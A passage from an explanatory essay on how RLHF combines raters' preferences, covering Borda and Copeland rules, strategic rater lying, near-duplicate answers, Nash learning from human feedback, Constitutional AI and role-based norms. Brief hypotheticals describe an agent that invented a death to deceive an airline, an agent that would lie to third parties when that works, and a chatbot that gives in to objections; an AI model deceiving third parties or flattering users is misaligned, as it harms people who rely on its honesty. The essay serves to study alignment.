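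Recording the full history in the state greatly increases the amount of data an agent needs. If each email uses one of two forms of address, 20 emails have 2²⁰ possible histories, or slightly more than a million. Suppose developers collect 1,000 ratings. The three states above would get more than 300 ratings each on average, but nearly all of the million histories would get none. An agent that treats every history as a new situation can't apply what it learned from one to another.

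A smaller memory avoids much of this problem, but someone has to decide what to remember, or the agent has to learn it from examples. Using several memories can also multiply the number of states. The construction in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (2017) pairs each original state with every combination of memory settings, so 100 states and three memories with five settings each could make 100 × 5³ = 12,500 states. For goals about totals, such as keeping spending within a range, a running total may be enough. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls this total "stock".

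Language models already have some of this memory, because they read the conversation so far before each reply. A reward model that reads the whole conversation can give a lower score to an assistant that switches from Maria's first name to her surname halfway through. Because almost no two conversations are the same, the reward model has to generalise from the ones that raters have judged. It may learn that raters dislike switching, or only that they dislike surnames.

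The assistant doesn't normally remember what it told other users. Developers could treat the thousand novelists' requests as one long episode and reward the assistant for each name it hasn't used recently. The assistant would then work through the list without choosing at random. For ten names, it would have to track up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of used and unused names, which is manageable, but names are unusually simple. To avoid giving a thousand people the same plot or the same advice, it would need a record of what it had told other users and a way to judge which of those conversations were similar.

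## What happens when many people's rankings of AI answers are combined?

Developers usually fit one reward model to the choices of many raters. If the raters disagree only because some were careless, the mistakes largely cancel out. But if they disagree about what makes a good answer, a single set of scores has to favour some raters' views over others', as the result of an election does.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare the two:

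| | Election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | A fixed list of candidates | Samples from an endless space of prompts and completions |
| Who takes part | A fixed set of voters | Raters who may not represent the model's users |
| What each person submits | Often a ranking of every candidate | Choices between a few pairs |
| What comes out | One winner, or the top few | A score for any text, including texts nobody has seen |

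An election would face the same task if the ballots also had to show how good next year's candidates will be.

### Which conditions carry over

Some conditions from social choice theory still make sense for RLHF once they are reformulated. One is unanimity, the Pareto principle in Arrow's theorem. For a reward model, it has to apply to scores and cover people and answers outside the data. In Dai and Fleisig's version, if everyone values answer a above answer b by more than some margin ε, the reward model must score a above b by more than ε.

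They also rewrite the Condorcet condition, under which a candidate who beats every rival in a majority vote must win. Their version uses the average value raters place on each answer. This is a substantial change because a few people with strong feelings can shift an average but not a majority.

Dai and Fleisig find no clear equivalent in RLHF for the rule that a candidate whom most voters rank first must win, or for the rule against ties, because a reward model doesn't pick a single winner. But the last step of RLHF pushes a language model towards the highest-scoring answers, so it still matters which answer scores highest.

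Even when everyone prefers one answer to another, a reward model trained on their comparisons can score the second answer higher. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a reward model scores all answers with the same formula, so fitting some comparisons well can make it get others wrong. Suppose a model can score answers only by their length. Everyone prefers a 101-word answer to a 100-word one, and everyone prefers both to a rambling 300-word answer. The two comparisons with the rambling answer outweigh the third, so the model learns that shorter is better and scores the 100-word answer above the 101-word one. Real reward models use far richer features, but researchers have proved that the problem isn't limited to simple formulas.

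### Why one reward model amounts to a Borda count

The Borda count ranks each candidate by the share of voters who prefer it to each rival, averaged over all rivals. The points system used earlier to illustrate Arrow's independence condition was a Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count.

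The proof is short. If we treat an answer's comparison with itself as a tie, the scores r that fit best satisfy, for every answer y,

average over z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))) = average over z of the share of raters who prefer y to z.

The right side is y's Borda count. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count gets a higher score. The result assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can set each answer's score independently.

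Suppose a user wants an opening line for a wedding speech, and the possible replies are a rude joke, a mild joke and a quotation. Of 100 raters, 55 rank them in that order, from best to worst. The other 45 rank the mild joke first, the quotation second and the rude joke last.

| | Against the rude joke | Against the mild joke | Against the quotation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude joke | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
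| Mild joke | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Quotation | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority of raters rank the rude joke first, but the mild joke gets the highest score, about 0.5 points above the rude joke's. The reward model therefore predicts that 63% of raters would choose the mild joke over the rude one, but only 45% do.

This may well be the better result for a wedding, since nobody ranks the mild joke last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, though critics say the rule rewards blandness.

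Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model, which can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. The rude joke wins two contests, the mild joke one and the quotation none, so the rude joke now comes first.

Raters could also change the winner by lying. If the 55 fans of the rude joke say they prefer the quotation to the mild joke, the averages become 55% for the rude joke, 50% for the quotation and 45% for the mild joke. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives raters an incentive to lie in this way. Dai and Fleisig consider the problem less pressing than in elections, because there are so many alternatives and the result is a set of scores. A single rater who sees a few random pairs will hardly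 know which lie would help, but an organised group that always voted down one kind of answer might succeed.

### Strong feelings and hidden reasons

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students with low incomes. Suppose that when an answer includes this information, 80% of users each lose 1 point because it wastes their time, and the other 20% each gain 10 points. Including it then gives an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user, but 80% of users rank the answer without it higher, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

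Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons don't always show which answer has the higher average value, so no better way of fitting the scores would solve the problem in general. They also warn that a system could be dangerous if it made the opposite mistake and followed whoever feels most strongly.

If every rater makes one comparison and the votes split evenly, the raters may all be indifferent, or they may form two camps with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to distinguish these cases.

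Another approach is to record the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one. Some raters in their dataset had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, but the training data didn't include which standard each rater had used. These standards conflict when people try to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions. An ordinary reward model scored the dangerous answer above a safe one in 25% of such cases. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, this fell to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers dropped only from 68% to 66%.

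### When near copies change the winner

The Borda count also depends on which answers happen to be in the comparison. Suppose a chatbot can describe Paris by writing about romance, art or food. Of the raters, 60% prefer romance to art, 65% prefer romance to food, and 80% prefer art to food. Now add a second food answer that differs from the first by a few words, so that raters split evenly between the two:

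| | Average with one food answer | Average with two food answers |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | (60 + 65) / 2 = 62.5% | (60 + 65 + 65) / 3 = 63.3% |
| Art | (40 + 80) / 2 = 60% | (40 + 80 + 80) / 3 = 66.7% |
| Food | (35 + 20) / 2 = 27.5% | (35 + 20 + 50) / 3 = 35% |

Art overtakes romance, although nobody has changed their mind. It does especially well against food, and that contest now counts twice.

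Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, found the same kind of reversal when they trained reward models on descriptions of Paris. Adding near copies moved the top score from a description about romance to one about art. A language model wrote the descriptions and played the raters, so the experiment shows that the reversal can happen but not how often it does. Language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer, which creates many opportunities for such reversals.

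Their remedy gives each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that lie closest to it. The two food answers then split the weight that one had before, and romance wins again. But the developer has to decide what "close" means. "Take this tablet with food" and "take this tablet without food" differ by only three letters but give a patient opposite instructions. Broome faced a similar question when he asked which differences make two outcomes distinct.

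### What happens when the model sees more detail

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how the outcome depends on the detail in which a reward model represents answers. Such a model first turns a text into a list of numbers, called features, and then computes a score from them. If two answers have the same features, they get the same score. Even a model that knew exactly how often raters choose each answer could therefore make two kinds of error:

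- **Embedding loss** comes from treating different answers as if they were the same.
- **Agreement cost** comes from choices that no single set of scores can reproduce.

In one example, two thirds of raters prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. If the features don't distinguish the first answer from the third, the model wrongly predicts an even split between them, an error called embedding loss.

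If the features distinguish all three answers, the model still makes an error, but for a different reason. Predicting a share of two thirds requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the circle would have to add up to about 2.08, but the gaps around any circle of three scores add up to zero. The model fits best by giving all three answers the same score, as it would with the poorer features, so the error is just as large.

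Dong and colleagues tested this on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations. As the features became more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A model with more features can fit the same data as well as before by giving the extra ones no weight, so the rise in total error presumably reflects how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores. Either way, describing the answers in more detail can reveal a disagreement but can't settle it. Dong and colleagues also show that training the features and the scores together isn't guaranteed to find the best balance.

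### Votes between whole models

One way to deal with such circles is to stop looking for scores. In a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues describe, developers compare policies directly. The chance that policy π beats policy π′ is

P(π over π′) = average share of raters who prefer π's answer to π′'s answer.

Developers then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the circle of three answers, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always gave the first answer would lose two thirds of its contests against one that always gave the third answer.

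The method also has an advantage when raters differ in how strongly they feel. Let η measure how sharply their choices respond to differences in value. When η is large, the best policy has at most about η/2 times the value of the one this method finds, and no method that uses only one comparison per rater can guarantee a lower ratio. With ordinary reward learning and no penalty for drift, the ratio can reach η or more.

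But the method protects minorities only when there is no clear majority winner. In the wedding example, the rude joke beats both alternatives, so the chosen policy always outputs it, even though 45 raters like it least.

This method also doesn't let people vote on a policy as a whole, because it only averages their choices between single answers. If ten names for a heroine are equally good, a policy that spreads its replies over all ten wins exactly half its comparisons with one that always answers "Iris", so a novelist who wants variety can't vote for it.

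In RLHF, people could instead judge the models that wrote the answers, a possibility Procaccia and colleagues mention. After using two chatbots for a month, someone might notice that one repeats itself or gives in whenever she objects, which she couldn't learn from one pair of replies. But she would see only the answers to her own questions, so she wouldn't know that 999 other novelists had been told "Iris". The developers also couldn't learn from her vote what to change.

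### Letting people rank principles

Another option is to ask people about written principles. In a method called Constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and developers train it on the revisions. In 2023, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic tried this with a list based on public input, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the resulting model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own list. People can also read and debate a list of principles much more easily than thousands of raters' choices.

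For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), more than 1,000 people from around the world gave their views on how models should behave. OpenAI compared these views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act. It found that people largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they didn't. LLMBase (2025) reports that the participants ranked four answers to each prompt rather than abstract principles. In a follow-up, OpenAI had people rate written criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this").

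In the *Beyond Preferences* (2026) survey, 50 people judged single principles and another 51 compared two complete constitutions. The second group said which constitution they would prefer personally and which they would prefer for governing AI across the United States. Arrow drew a similar distinction between people's tastes and their values.

Agreement with a principle may mean little. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that most people endorse abstract principles such as "respect autonomy", perhaps without having thought about them, and that the wording may affect how many agree. Its example is "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which differ slightly in meaning, although the paper calls them logically equivalent. When Maria's agent invented a death, it deceived the airline but not its user, so it broke the first rule and kept the second.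 Someone who endorses only one of them may have a good reason.

A more serious difficulty is that people who agree on a principle can disagree about which answers it supports. Suppose Ben and Clara both think that a chatbot's reply to Leila, who has failed her driving test again, should be honest and kind. The chatbot writes, "You aren't ready yet, but you'll pass in the end." Ben thinks it is unkind to tell Leila she isn't ready, while Clara thinks it is dishonest to promise that she'll pass, because nobody can know that.

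| | Is it honest? | Is it kind? | Is it acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The reply passes if developers take a vote on each part of the principle, but fails if they take a vote on the reply itself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it arises here even though all three people accept the same principle.

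*Against Coercion* (2026) raises the more basic objection that even experts in ethics and law would not all agree on any list of values. Supporters can answer that parliaments pass laws without such agreement. But some people are then outvoted, and a model trained on the list applies it to them too. Halpern and colleagues add that writing a constitution is itself a way of combining preferences, and that someone still has to use discretion when its principles conflict.

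### Norms for a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that raters' preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment. A rater usually answers a question such as "Which reply is more helpful?" rather than reporting which one she wants for herself. Her choice is therefore evidence about a standard, much as a driving examiner's marks are evidence about what counts as good driving. The researchers propose aligning each AI system with the standards that suit its role.

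Suppose users are asked whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answer doesn't settle whether the model should write them, and one could argue that the copyright holders deserve a veto.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest standards for a general assistant, such as admitting uncertainty about what a person wants, leaving hard choices to her, and refusing to harm others on her behalf. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives examples for two more specialised roles. A tutor should follow the professional ethics of teaching, and a mediator should be fair and impartial.

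*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) expresses the idea as a formula. In situation s, an agent chooses the action a with the largest v(s, a) among those its role permits. The agent judges by value alone if the role permits everything, and only the rules matter if v is always zero.

Tom doesn't care how an agent recovers his money, so an agent that followed his preferences would lie to the airline, because lying works more often. If the agent's role rules out lying to third parties, it will write the most effective honest email for both Tom and Maria. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that agents built around individual preferences are likely to ignore or abuse such norms as they take over work from people.

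The strongest objection is that somebody has to choose the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave this to a collective decision, which again raises the problems of voting on principles. The norms may also still be based on preferences. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems follow rules that people would agree to because everyone benefits, and it defines benefit in terms of people's preferences or welfare.

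Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that a preference about a rule is different from a preference about an answer. Tom may be happy for his own agent to lie but still choose honesty as the rule for all agents, because other people's agents will be writing to him.

That reply works best where people already know what a role requires. A driving instructor should tell Leila what she did wrong, and a friend should probably comfort her first. A general chatbot can act as either, and people have had only a few years to work out what they expect of it. Existing norms aren't always a safe guide either, because many are oppressive, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge.
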